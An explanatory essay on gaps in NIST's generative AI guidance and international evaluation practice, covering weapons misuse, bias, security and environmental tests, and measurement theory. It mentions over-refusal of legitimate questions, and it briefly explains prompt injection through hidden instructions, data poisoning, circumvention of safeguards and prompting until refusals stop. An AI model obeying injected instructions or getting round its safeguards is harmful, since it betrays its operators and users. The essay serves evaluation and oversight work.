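# Why guidance on generative AI lacks measurable tests for weapons misuse, bias, information security and environmental impact

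## The US guidance on generative AI and the terms used to judge a test

Generative AI is software that learns patterns in text, images, audio or video and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published mostly voluntary guidance on the harm it can do. A typical document lists risks and recommends that organisations test for them, but rarely specifies what to measure, how to measure it or what limit to apply. This gap is notable in the United States because the agency that wrote the main guidance is also the country's measurement laboratory.

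### NIST, the AI RMF and the Profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, issues reference materials and develops technical standards, but it has no power to regulate AI companies. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a resource for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, or AI RMF, in 2023 after a public request for information, three workshops and two drafts.

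An organisation that follows the AI RMF works through four functions. Under "govern" it writes policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will accept. Under "map" it records what the system is for, who will use it and whom it might harm, and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under "measure" it tests and monitors the risks identified under "map", and under "manage" it decides which of them to treat and how. The framework is not a checklist, and organisations may pick the parts that suit them. NIST also declines to prescribe a tolerable level of risk. It leaves the choice of metrics, and of "the precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgment. Some limits are therefore missing because NIST left them for others to set, and better science would not supply them.

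Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave NIST 270 days to produce the companion document for generative AI. NIST published a first draft on 29 April 2024. On 26 July, the day of the deadline, it published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). NIST uses the term "profile" for a document that applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology, and this one is known as the Profile.

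Four of the twelve risks in the US guidance concern weapons, bias, information security and the environment. The other eight are confabulation (false statements made with confidence), violent or hateful content, data privacy, poor arrangements between people and AI systems, information integrity, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and the supply chain for data and components. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports more than 200 suggested actions. These favour the interests of the public working group that NIST consulted, which considered only governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller that NIST had ignored requests from many groups to include the risk to workers and the labour market.

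President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Profile remains on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, where the agency announces that it is revising the framework.

### Risk, and the remark about immature science

In both documents, NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose a billing chatbot makes an error that costs a customer $100, and makes it 1,000 times a year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Now suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Its expected loss is also $100,000 a year.

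The company can count its billing errors within a week, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe by counting past cases. If a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage and its chance lies anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss lies anywhere between $10,000 and $10 million, and a more exact damage figure would not narrow that range. The size of the harm can also be the unknown part. An auditor might establish that an image generator shows a woman in only 20 of every 100 pictures of a judge without knowing how much harm the pictures do.

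A test of a model on its own usually yields neither quantity. Working out the probability of an attack from a high score on biology questions requires further estimates of how many people would try, what stops them now, and how far the model's answers would help them get past it. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

NIST's much-quoted remark about immature science is part of a longer explanation of why the risks of generative AI are hard to estimate. NIST writes that some risks are unknown and therefore hard to scope. Scoping a test means deciding which harms, systems, users and stages of use it covers. Other risks are known but hard to estimate because many kinds of people use these systems for many purposes, with varied inputs and outputs. Estimation is made harder still by how little outsiders can see of the data developers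 train their models on, and by "the generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety today".

These obstacles call for different remedies. Developers could disclose their training data at any time, which would let evaluators check whether it included the test questions. Better instruments will not narrow the range of uses. Measurement research can help most with the last obstacle, so immaturity explains less of the vagueness than readers might assume when they see the phrase about it quoted alone.

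Eighteen months earlier, NIST had listed seven difficulties in measuring AI risk in the AI RMF. These included the lack of agreement on robust and verifiable methods, differences between laboratory results and real settings, and the lack of a human baseline for systems that take over human work. Developers and the companies that deploy their models may also use metrics that do not match. People can game a metric or come to rely on it in ways its designers did not expect.

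NIST limited the Profile to risks for which some empirical evidence existed at the time of writing, leaving out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. That is a defensible rule for a guidance document, since nobody can check advice about harms that nobody has observed. But evidence comes from measurement, so the rule also tends to exclude risks that researchers cannot yet measure. It did not exclude every future risk, however. The account of weapons misuse begins with the words "In the future", and the research that NIST summarises there had found little effect so far.

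NIST later wrote that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". The statement appears in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026.

### The parts of a measurable test

A car's exhaust test is a familiar example of a complete measurement. The table compares its five parts with those of a test of whether an AI model helps beginners in a laboratory.

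| Part | What it settles | Car exhaust | AI help in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | The concept the tester wants to measure | Nitrogen oxides that a car emits in ordinary driving | How far the model helps a novice with laboratory work |
| Instrument | The procedure that turns the concept into a number | A gas analyser on the exhaust while the car follows a set speed schedule on rollers | A trial in which novices attempt set tasks and assessors score them |
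| Baseline | What would happen without the thing under test | Nitrogen oxides already in the laboratory air, which technicians subtract | The same tasks with internet search alone |
| Threshold | The level that triggers a consequence | 80 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car under the EU's Euro 6 rules | None in the AI RMF; each organisation chooses its own |
| Stated uncertainty | How far the true value may lie from the reading | The analyser's known error and the variation between runs | The number of participants and the spread of their results |

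Each part serves a purpose. Without the baseline, the laboratory would attribute pollution from the traffic outside to the car. Without the uncertainty, a reading of 78 milligrams would look like a pass, even though an error of 5 milligrams either way means the car may well be over the limit.

A test can have all five and still give a misleading result. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected the official test and cut emissions while it lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The analysers worked correctly, but the test lacked validity, which has two relevant senses. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, and external validity is the degree to which its result holds in real use. Measurement theory covers how to argue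 for either.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. An analyser that always reads a fifth too low is reliable, even though its readings are wrong. The term can be confusing because it has another use in this field. Following an international standard, NIST calls an AI system reliable when it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. This describes the system, and a test of that system may or may not be reliable itself.

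A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 80 per cent, but its accuracy on similar questions in general may differ. If the 100 are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the general accuracy runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. Benchmark writers do not usually draw their questions at random, so this interval may be too narrow. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" in NIST AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of evaluation, and notes that the two need different calculations.

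In red-teaming, testers try in a structured way to make a system fail or produce harmful output. One success proves that the failure is possible, but even a hundred unsuccessful attempts can't rule it out, because the testers may have missed the approach that works.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with baseline tools such as internet search. In a hypothetical trial, 30 of 100 novices complete a task with the model and 25 of another 100 complete it with search alone. The uplift is 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +17 points, so the result is consistent with a real gain, no gain or a small loss. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the agency's first draft of guidance on running such comparisons, released on 24 November 2026, more than two years after the Profile.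 The agency is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

### Four risks

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse is the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2024 NIST reported research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. It added that the eventual effect would depend on which barriers hold malicious people back and whether AI helps overcome them. If the barrier is equipment or practical skill, a test of how much a model knows does not measure whether AI helps overcome it.

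Harmful bias includes AI systems amplifying existing prejudice or working less well for some groups or languages. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that when the harm is a disparity between groups, the right baseline for comparison can be difficult to establish, and people then disagree about whether the disparity is a harm at all. The agency avoids this problem by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would be without an AI system.

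Information security risks arise both because attackers may use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in other systems and because AI systems can be attacked. In prompt injection, for example, someone feeds an AI system instructions that make it behave in ways its operator did not intend, sometimes by hiding them in a document that the system later retrieves. NIST describes computer and data security in general as a mature field with standard practices, but expects those practices may have to change for AI.

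The environmental impact of generative AI comes from the computing power used to train and run models. NIST cites an estimate that training a single large language model emits about as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. However, the agency found no agreed method for estimating this impact. Meters can measure electricity use accurately, but an estimate also depends on which machines, activities and stages are included in the total.

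The tasks of NIST's testing centre include evaluating weapons and cybersecurity risks, but not bias or environmental impact. NIST founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under plans set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026. Its national-security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Bias and environmental impact are also close to subjects that the White House wants removed from the AI RMF. In a notice above the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST reports that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked it with eliminating references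 to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

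## What guidance documents specify for the four risks

NIST arranged the Profile's suggested actions in tables that follow the AI RMF. Each row has an identifier, an instruction and tags for the risks it applies to. MS-2.6-006, for example, is the sixth action under "Measure 2.6", the part of the framework on safety testing. This layout lets a reader check, for each risk, how much of a test NIST supplied. A missing part shows only that NIST didn't recommend anything for it, since a method may still have existed elsewhere.

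| Risk | NIST's definition, shortened | Main measurements suggested | Missing parts of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Easier access to harmful information or design capabilities for CBRN weapons and other dangerous materials | Verify that systems "properly handle" queries that may lead to weapons creation (MS-2.6-006); regularly evaluate ways round the safety measures (MS-2.6-007) | Instrument: no set of queries and no scoring rule. Baseline: none. Threshold: left to the organisation |
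| Information security | Lower barriers to cyberattacks, and more ways to attack AI systems themselves | Identify metrics for the effectiveness of security measures (MS-2.7-004); red-team against listed kinds of attack (MS-2.7-007) | Instrument: kinds of attack, but no procedure or scoring rule. Baseline: none. Threshold: none |
| Harmful bias | Amplified prejudice, and worse performance for some groups or languages | Apply benchmarks, three of them named (MS-2.11-001); apply fairness metrics, field tests and red-teaming (MS-2.11-002) | Instrument: partly supplied. Baseline: unsettled where the harm is a gap between groups. Threshold: no largest acceptable gap |
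| Environmental impact | Effects of the heavy computing needed to train and run models | "Measure or estimate" energy and water use in training, fine-tuning and deployment (MS-2.12-003) | Instrument: no method and no system boundary. Baseline: none. Threshold: none |

### The measurement actions in detail

NIST's main CBRN action depends on the word "properly". Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 questions about dangerous materials and it refuses 990 of them. Whether it handled the questions properly depends on what the other ten answers contained, and NIST offers no rule for scoring them. NIST also sets no limit on how often a chatbot may refuse legitimate questions, such as a pharmacist's question about a toxic drug.

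A refusal rate also measures the safeguard, and the underlying model may be able to do much more than the safeguard allows. The action on circumvention partly addresses this, because a user who gets around the safeguard gains access to that ability. Neither action measures uplift. NIST compares language models with search engines when it describes the risk, but it does not include that baseline in the test.

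Other actions suggest that NIST expected better measurement tools to come from elsewhere. It advises organisations to evaluate "novel methods and technologies" for measuring CBRN and cyber risks, and to include "standardized measurement protocols" in their policies, but names no protocols. NIST says a company that plans to develop a highly capable model should first write a plan for periodic CBRN and cyber tests. The company should also consider minimum thresholds when deciding whether to release a system, but it chooses those thresholds itself. NIST tags the threshold advice as relevant to CBRN misuse but not to the other three risks, though separate actions cover criteria for switching off an insecure system and tolerances for biased output.

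NIST does recommend a specific tool for CBRN misuse, information security and bias, its own Dioptra software for running tests on AI models. An evaluator who uses Dioptra still has to decide what to ask the model, how to score the answers and what to compare them with.

For information security, NIST's examples of metrics include the number of unauthorised access attempts. If a company logs 200 attempts in January and 400 in February, it may have become a more attractive target, its detection may have improved, or its service may have gained users. The count can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and it leaves out every attempt that nobody noticed. A success rate would be more useful, but it requires a known number of attacks, which red-teaming provides.

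The red-teaming action lists many targets, including prompt injection, data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and "sponge examples" (inputs designed to waste computing power). It does not specify how many people should try, for how long, with what access to the system, or what counts as a success. Two companies could both report that they had followed the advice, one after an afternoon's work by two employees and the other after a month's work by a hired team.

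NIST was more exact about watermarks and other marks that identify AI-generated content, asking for rates of false positives and false negatives. If a detector misses 50 of 1,000 AI-generated pictures and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 photographs, its false-negative rate is 5 per cent and its false-positive rate is 2 per cent. Another laboratory can check these rates. The origin of content was one of the four subjects that NIST's public working group considered, so the difference in detail may reflect where the group spent its time as much as how hard each risk is to measure.

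Bias has the most complete instructions of the four risks. NIST names three benchmarks for it. One is Winogender Schemas, pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, which evaluators use to check whether a system links pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. NIST lists another as "Real Hateful or Harmful Prompts". In the April draft, NIST had called it "Real Toxicity Prompts", which is close to the dataset's actual name. The agency apparently replaced the word "toxicity" throughout the document, including in the benchmark's name.

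The fairness metrics can be calculated only from decisions or numbers. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject". Demographic parity holds if the model selects the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity holds if it selects the same share of the qualified applicants from each group, and equalised odds holds if it also selects the same share of the unqualified ones. NIST lists all three as examples without saying which to prefer or how large a difference is acceptable. None of them applies directly to a chatbot that gives career advice in free text.

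For free text, NIST suggests prompts that differ only in the group they mention, field tests with members of different groups, and human review of a sample of real traffic. Reviewing a sample is one of the few suggestions that would measure how often a harm occurs in use. If reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen answers and find six that denigrate a group, the rate is 0.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.65 per cent. Reviewers must first agree on what counts as denigration, and the company must let them read users' conversations.

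In the environmental action, NIST also advises organisations to weigh the resources a model uses in operation against the extra resources that training requires. Suppose a company uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours to train a smaller copy of its model, and the copy saves 0.1 watt-hours on each query. The savings equal the training energy after 100 million queries. The company can calculate this only if it has metered both figures and can forecast demand. NIST doesn't specify whether the company should also count a share of the energy used to train the original model, which would change the answer.

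Under a separate action on construct validity, MS-2.13-001, organisations should build a "measurement error model" for each metric they use before release, describing how the score relates to the quantity of interest. Suppose an automatic detector flags 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers as hateful. If human checks show that it misses a third of the hateful answers and never flags a harmless one, the true rate is 0.05 ÷ (2/3), or 7.5 per cent. NIST tags this action for bias, confabulation and information integrity, but not for CBRN misuse or information security. The omission is odd, because a score on a set of questions is at least as indirect a measure of the risk of a real attack as a detector's output is of hateful speech.

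### Provisions for risks that nobody has measured

Under Measure 1.1 of the AI RMF, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. In the Profile's corresponding action, MS-1.1-009, NIST asks them to record each such risk and explain why they are not measuring it, and lists technological limits, lack of resources and "trustworthy considerations" as possible reasons. A company might record that its coding assistant could help an inexperienced attacker, and that it has not measured the effect because a trial with people would cost too much. Such a record helps a board or an auditor distinguish a risk that the company tested and found small from one that it never tested.

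However, NIST tags this action only for information integrity, although its wording covers all risks. The tags matter because NIST planned to put the Profile online so that organisations could search it by keyword and risk. A company that searched for CBRN misuse, bias, information security or environmental impact would not find the advice on what to do when it cannot measure those risks.

"Measure 3.2" concerns risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or for which no metric exists. NIST's April draft listed four actions for organisations: check whether existing measurement methods suited their use of the system, document how often harms occurred and how severe they were, set up ways of spotting new risks with outside help, and identify a way of measuring where none existed. In the final text, NIST kept only the action on spotting new risks, with tags for confabulation and for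 the way people work with AI systems.

There is a case for deleting the instruction to find a missing method, since a hospital or bank that has bought a chatbot is unlikely to invent one if the national measurement laboratory has none. Deleting the action on frequency and severity is a greater loss, because those two quantities make up risk under NIST's definition and a company can start recording them before any benchmark exists. A later action in the final text still covers records of errors, near-misses and negative impacts, but NIST tags it only for confabulation and information integrity.

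In an appendix, NIST describes the limits of tests that developers run before releasing a system. Developers may apply these tests unsystematically, or in conditions that do not match the system's later use. The agency also warns against inferring too much from a model's results in video games, intelligence tests or professional licensing exams, which were designed for humans. A bar exam, for instance, samples the knowledge of candidates who have also spent years learning to read a client's papers, but an AI model may pass it without that skill.

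NIST also cautions that attempts to get round a model's safeguards may not systematically assess validity or reliability. This limits its own advice, because red-teaming is the main measurement it suggests for information security. It notes that red-teaming results depend on who the testers are and that organisations should analyse the results further before acting on them. In the same appendix, it describes field tests, in which large groups of users work with a system under realistic conditions, as a way to estimate how likely a risk is. A company can run such a test for bias or faulty advice, but it can't ethically run one for weapons misuse with real malicious users, so evaluators have to use substitutes.

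Some effects cannot be measured by testing a single system. NIST writes that current gaps make it hard to estimate effects that build up over time or across society. This is partly true of environmental impact. A company can meter its own data centre, but the effect on a region's water or electricity supply also depends on what every other company there is doing.

### How the text changed between April and July 2024

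In the April draft, NIST called the weapons risk "CBRN Information" and defined it as easier access to harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the final version in July, NIST renamed it "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added "design capabilities" to the definition. The risk now included specialised AI tools for chemical and biological design, which NIST had already discussed in the draft, noting that they might generate structures absent from language models' training data.

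This wider description of the risk affects what a test has to cover. A set of questions can show whether a chatbot gives out information, but a specialised design tool may not take questions and may have no safeguard that refuses a request. Yet NIST's main test, the action on handling malicious queries, has exactly the same wording in both versions.

In the final version, the agency also removed the draft's conclusion that the language models of the day lacked the capability to plan a biological attack. It kept the comparison with search engines but limited it to models available at the time of the studies. This is more defensible because a study that finds little difference between two groups of people supports a conclusion about those people, that task and that model, but is much weaker evidence of what the model could do for someone else.

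In July, NIST added a statement that no agreed method exists for estimating environmental impact. It also deleted an action on tracking improvements in how that impact is measured, which was the only instruction to companies about improving the method.

Much of the other editing removed repetition. The number of actions on security and resilience fell from 25 to nine, and the number on fairness and bias fell from 11 to five. Some of the deleted security actions were administrative, such as counting the users who had completed security training. NIST also dropped the label "foundational", which the draft had used to mark some parts of the AI RMF as the minimum that an organisation should do. The label had applied to evaluating bias but not to evaluating security or environmental impact.

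### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

A year after the Profile, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for the guidance to drop its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values, where the White House argues that AI bought by the federal government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The White House gives a political reason for the change and does not argue in the passage that these subjects are impossible to measure.

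NIST has not yet published the revised framework, and the original text of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is still online. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, lists the framework under its original name and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

How much NIST will have to cut depends on how broadly it reads the instruction. None of the three terms appears in the executive summary of the 2023 text. The closest passages there mention "inequitable" outcomes, harm to the planet, sustainability, and fairness "with their harmful biases managed" as a feature of trustworthy AI. If NIST reads the instruction narrowly, it could keep all of these passages and every measurement of error rates by group and of electricity use, since neither kind of measurement requires the words "diversity" or "climate change". A broad reading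 would remove the reasons for making those measurements, and probably the measurements too.

The White House instruction also names only the AI RMF. The Profile is a separate document with categories for information integrity, bias and environmental impact, but NIST built its tables on the AI RMF's numbering. If NIST deletes the part of the framework on fairness or environmental impact, the Profile's actions under that part will refer to something that no longer exists.

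### Later guidance on how to run a test

Guidance since 2025 has concentrated on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program gives a model questions or tasks and scores the results. In January 2026 NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers these evaluations for language models and for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results.

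NIST acknowledges that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". It chose them because they are common and suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. That is a sensible place to begin, but it means NIST based the choice on convenience rather than the size of the risks. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and it released a draft on uplift studies in November.

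Guidance with a narrower scope then came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had dropped its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The network published this first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. Members also discussed open problems in evaluating AI agents at the meeting, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

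*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It gives them much more help with measurement than the Profile does. It recommends that they first write down why the test is necessary, then define precisely what it is meant to measure and list what the definition leaves out. If the thing being measured has several components, they should measure each one separately. For example, a low score on biology questions in a foreign language could reflect weak biology or weak language skills.

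Next, evaluators should check the benchmark. They should read some of the questions, consider whether the model may have seen them in training, and check for saturation, which occurs when the best models all score so highly that the benchmark no longer separates them. To judge whether a score of 10 per cent is good or bad, they need a baseline, such as the score of human experts on the same questions.

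Much of the document concerns capability elicitation, the work of finding out what a model can do. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 50 per cent. If the refused questions are no harder than the rest, its ability is closer to 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent. An evaluator should report the lower figure to show what an ordinary user will receive, but estimating what a determined attacker could extract requires the higher figure, which means trying different prompts until the refusals stop. Either figure is usable only if the evaluator says which one the test was meant to find.

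The Network acknowledges that automated scoring tends to favour constructs that a machine can score easily, even when the evaluator is interested in something else. Evaluators should therefore decide deliberately whether to automate, and compare the automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. This weakness could affect whole fields as well as single tests, because organisations have a reason to test whatever a benchmark can capture if the available guidance covers only automated benchmarks.

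The Network leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, expert assessments of professional skills, propensity tests, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. It also does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* repeats these exclusions and recommends the practices as a way to make results more reliable and easier to interpret.

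These exclusions remove much of what the four risks require. Evaluators need uplift studies to assess weapons misuse. For information security, they need red-teaming to find out whether prompt injection works and tests of agents to find out whether a model can carry out an attack. Many questions about bias, such as how often an image generator shows a judge as a man, call for propensity tests, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The document does not mention environmental impact, because it is not a form of model behaviour. The interpretation of results is also out of scope, so the Network does not say how an organisation should decide whether a score is bad enough to act on.

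The Network excludes uplift studies and tests of agents but refers readers to other guidance on both. For uplift studies, it cites suggestions by RAND, a US research organisation. For agents, it cites NIST AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It also notes that many of its own practices apply to tests of agents, but that these tests raise further problems, such as how to isolate the agent from real computer systems.

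The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a standard for the quality of tests. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the tester set out to vary or measure, rather than a fault in the set-up. A scoring program that marks correct answers wrong because of a stray comma would undermine it. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and reach the same result.

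Unlike the Profile, these requirements give an auditor grounds to reject a poor test, but they leave the developer to find a good one. A flawless, repeatable test of textbook knowledge would meet two of the three conditions. The developer would still have to show that textbook knowledge predicts anything about an attack. The chapter's list of risks that developers must always consider includes CBRN misuse, attacks on computer systems, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, but not bias or environmental impact.

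For information security, NIST is still working on a common vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. Shared terms have to come early because two laboratories can't compare success rates for "prompt injection" if they use the term for different attacks, so the guides to assessing security, which would contain the measurements, are still to come.

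### Why a part of a test is missing

Research can fill only some of these gaps. A gap may exist because nobody has a method for measuring the risk, because the method is too sensitive to publish, or because policy has put the risk out of scope. The documents seldom state which reason applies, so readers have to infer it from other evidence.

Methods are most clearly lacking for measuring effects that build up across society and for estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack. The problem with measuring environmental impact is instead a lack of agreement on what to count. A standards committee could settle much of that by convention, as accountants do when they decide how to spread the cost of a building over its life.

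The CBRN actions include no baseline, but the studies that NIST cited had used one, so a missing method is a poor explanation. The agency may have judged those studies too few or too costly for most organisations to copy. Sensitivity may be another reason, because a published list of weapons questions would let developers train their models on the answers and might reveal which steps experts consider hardest.

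Keeping the questions private reduces both dangers, and the Network recommends it as a protection against models that have already seen the test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which also grades models with exclusive data. However, outsiders cannot check whether private questions measure what the evaluator says they do. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing everything except the questions: how many there are, who wrote them, how assessors score the answers, how experts perform and how much the result varies between runs. When a public document contains none of this, readers cannot tell whether a private test exists.

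An omission is easiest to attribute to policy when an earlier text shows that a method was available. NIST named benchmarks and fairness metrics for bias in 2024, so if the revised AI RMF omits bias, the state of measurement science will not explain the omission. The missing thresholds also result largely from policy, since NIST chose to leave them to each organisation.

Organisations could record such reasons under the Profile's existing action on risks that they cannot measure. NIST's examples of reasons include technological limits and lack of resources, but not secrecy or a decision to leave the subject out.

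## Measurement theory: why a risk is harder to measure than a skill

To build one of the missing instruments, an evaluator has to turn a word such as "harmful" into a number. Social scientists have faced this problem for more than fifty years, because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and social class. Their approach is called measurement theory. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied it to computer systems that score people in *Measurement and Fairness*, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied it to generative AI in *Position*.

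### From a concept to a score

Even measuring a person's height requires decisions, as Jacobs and Wallach point out. Someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may matter more than standing height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors are as often too high as too low, the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the errors are mostly in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them. Men on dating websites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so a researcher who compared the sexes using a million profiles would get a precise estimate of the height difference that was too large.

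To measure less tangible things, Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels, adapting a scheme from political science. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the term to things someone could observe. The instrument is the procedure for observing them, including any scoring rules, classifiers and instructions for human annotators. The measurements are the resulting scores.

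Their main example is text that demeans social groups. To systematise it, an evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She then draws on linguistics and psychology to list patterns that demean a group, such as comparing its members to animals or to a disease. She must also specify how to combine the patterns, in this case by adding up their occurrences. Once the concept is systematised, she builds the instrument by recruiting annotators, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running a pilot study.

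A colleague may object that her list omits slurs, and disabled people may object that it omits descriptions of them as "inspirational". Both objections concern the definition of "demeaning". A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument, and a programmer can fix it without revisiting the definition.

People who can't read code can still argue about a definition if someone has written it down. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the choice of questions or in the annotators' own views. The word "properly" in NIST's main CBRN action is likewise a background concept with no definition.

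The evaluator must also test the scores, starting with their reliability. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. He had more than 26 years' experience, so his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, and the scores probably reflected something else.

They describe seven kinds of evidence for validity. The scores should look plausible (face validity), cover the whole concept and nothing else (content validity), agree with established measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other concepts (discriminant validity). The scores should also predict related facts that were not used to produce them (predictive validity) and support well-founded hypotheses (hypothesis validity). The evaluator should also consider what happens when people use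 the scores (consequential validity).

Any one of these can mislead by itself. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as a new offence. This measure includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree well with those of another tool built on arrest records, because both would share the flaw.

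### Two teams measure "harmful output"

Suppose that two careful teams set out to measure how often the same chatbot produces harmful output. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Anything people might call harmful, from insults to help with a crime | The same |
| Systematised concept | Text that would help someone commit a violent crime or that demeans a group | An answer that leaves the person who asked worse off, including wrong or withheld medical advice |
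| Outputs examined | Answers to 1,000 prompts written to provoke failures | 1,500 ordinary conversations, chosen at random |
| Instrument | An automatic classifier, checked against human labels | Two nurses who read each conversation, and a doctor who settles disagreements |
| Score | 40 answers, or 4 per cent | 18 conversations, or 1.2 per cent |

Neither team has made a mistake, and collecting more data would not bring their scores closer together. If the developer makes the chatbot refuse more requests, Team A's score will fall, but Team B's may rise because someone who asks what to do after an accidental overdose would no longer get an answer.

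Teams that examine identical outputs can also report different failure rates if they define failure differently. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The strict one counts only harmful answers, the medium one adds any other answer that should have been a refusal, and the broad one adds gibberish. If 5 of 1,000 answers are harmful, 20 others should have been refusals and 15 more are gibberish, the failure rate is 0.5, 2.5 or 4 per cent.

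The choice of annotators matters too. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds: sociolinguists, who know the patterns; members of the groups concerned, who know how such text feels; and crowdworkers, who are cheap but may need more training. They also discuss which outputs to sample. Outputs from ordinary use are the right sample for estimating what a typical user will meet, while outputs from adversarial use may be better for designing safeguards.

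Developers cannot sample ordinary use of a chatbot before its release. Replaying conversations from an older system does not solve the problem, because what people type depends on the answers they have just received. Developers can simulate users instead, but they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

### What lies outside the model

A mathematics test has to pass through the same four levels, and educators disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. But a correct solution is itself an example of the skill, and an expert can check it immediately. A dangerous answer is at most a step towards an injury, because someone also has to ask for it, believe it and act on it, and other people may intervene.

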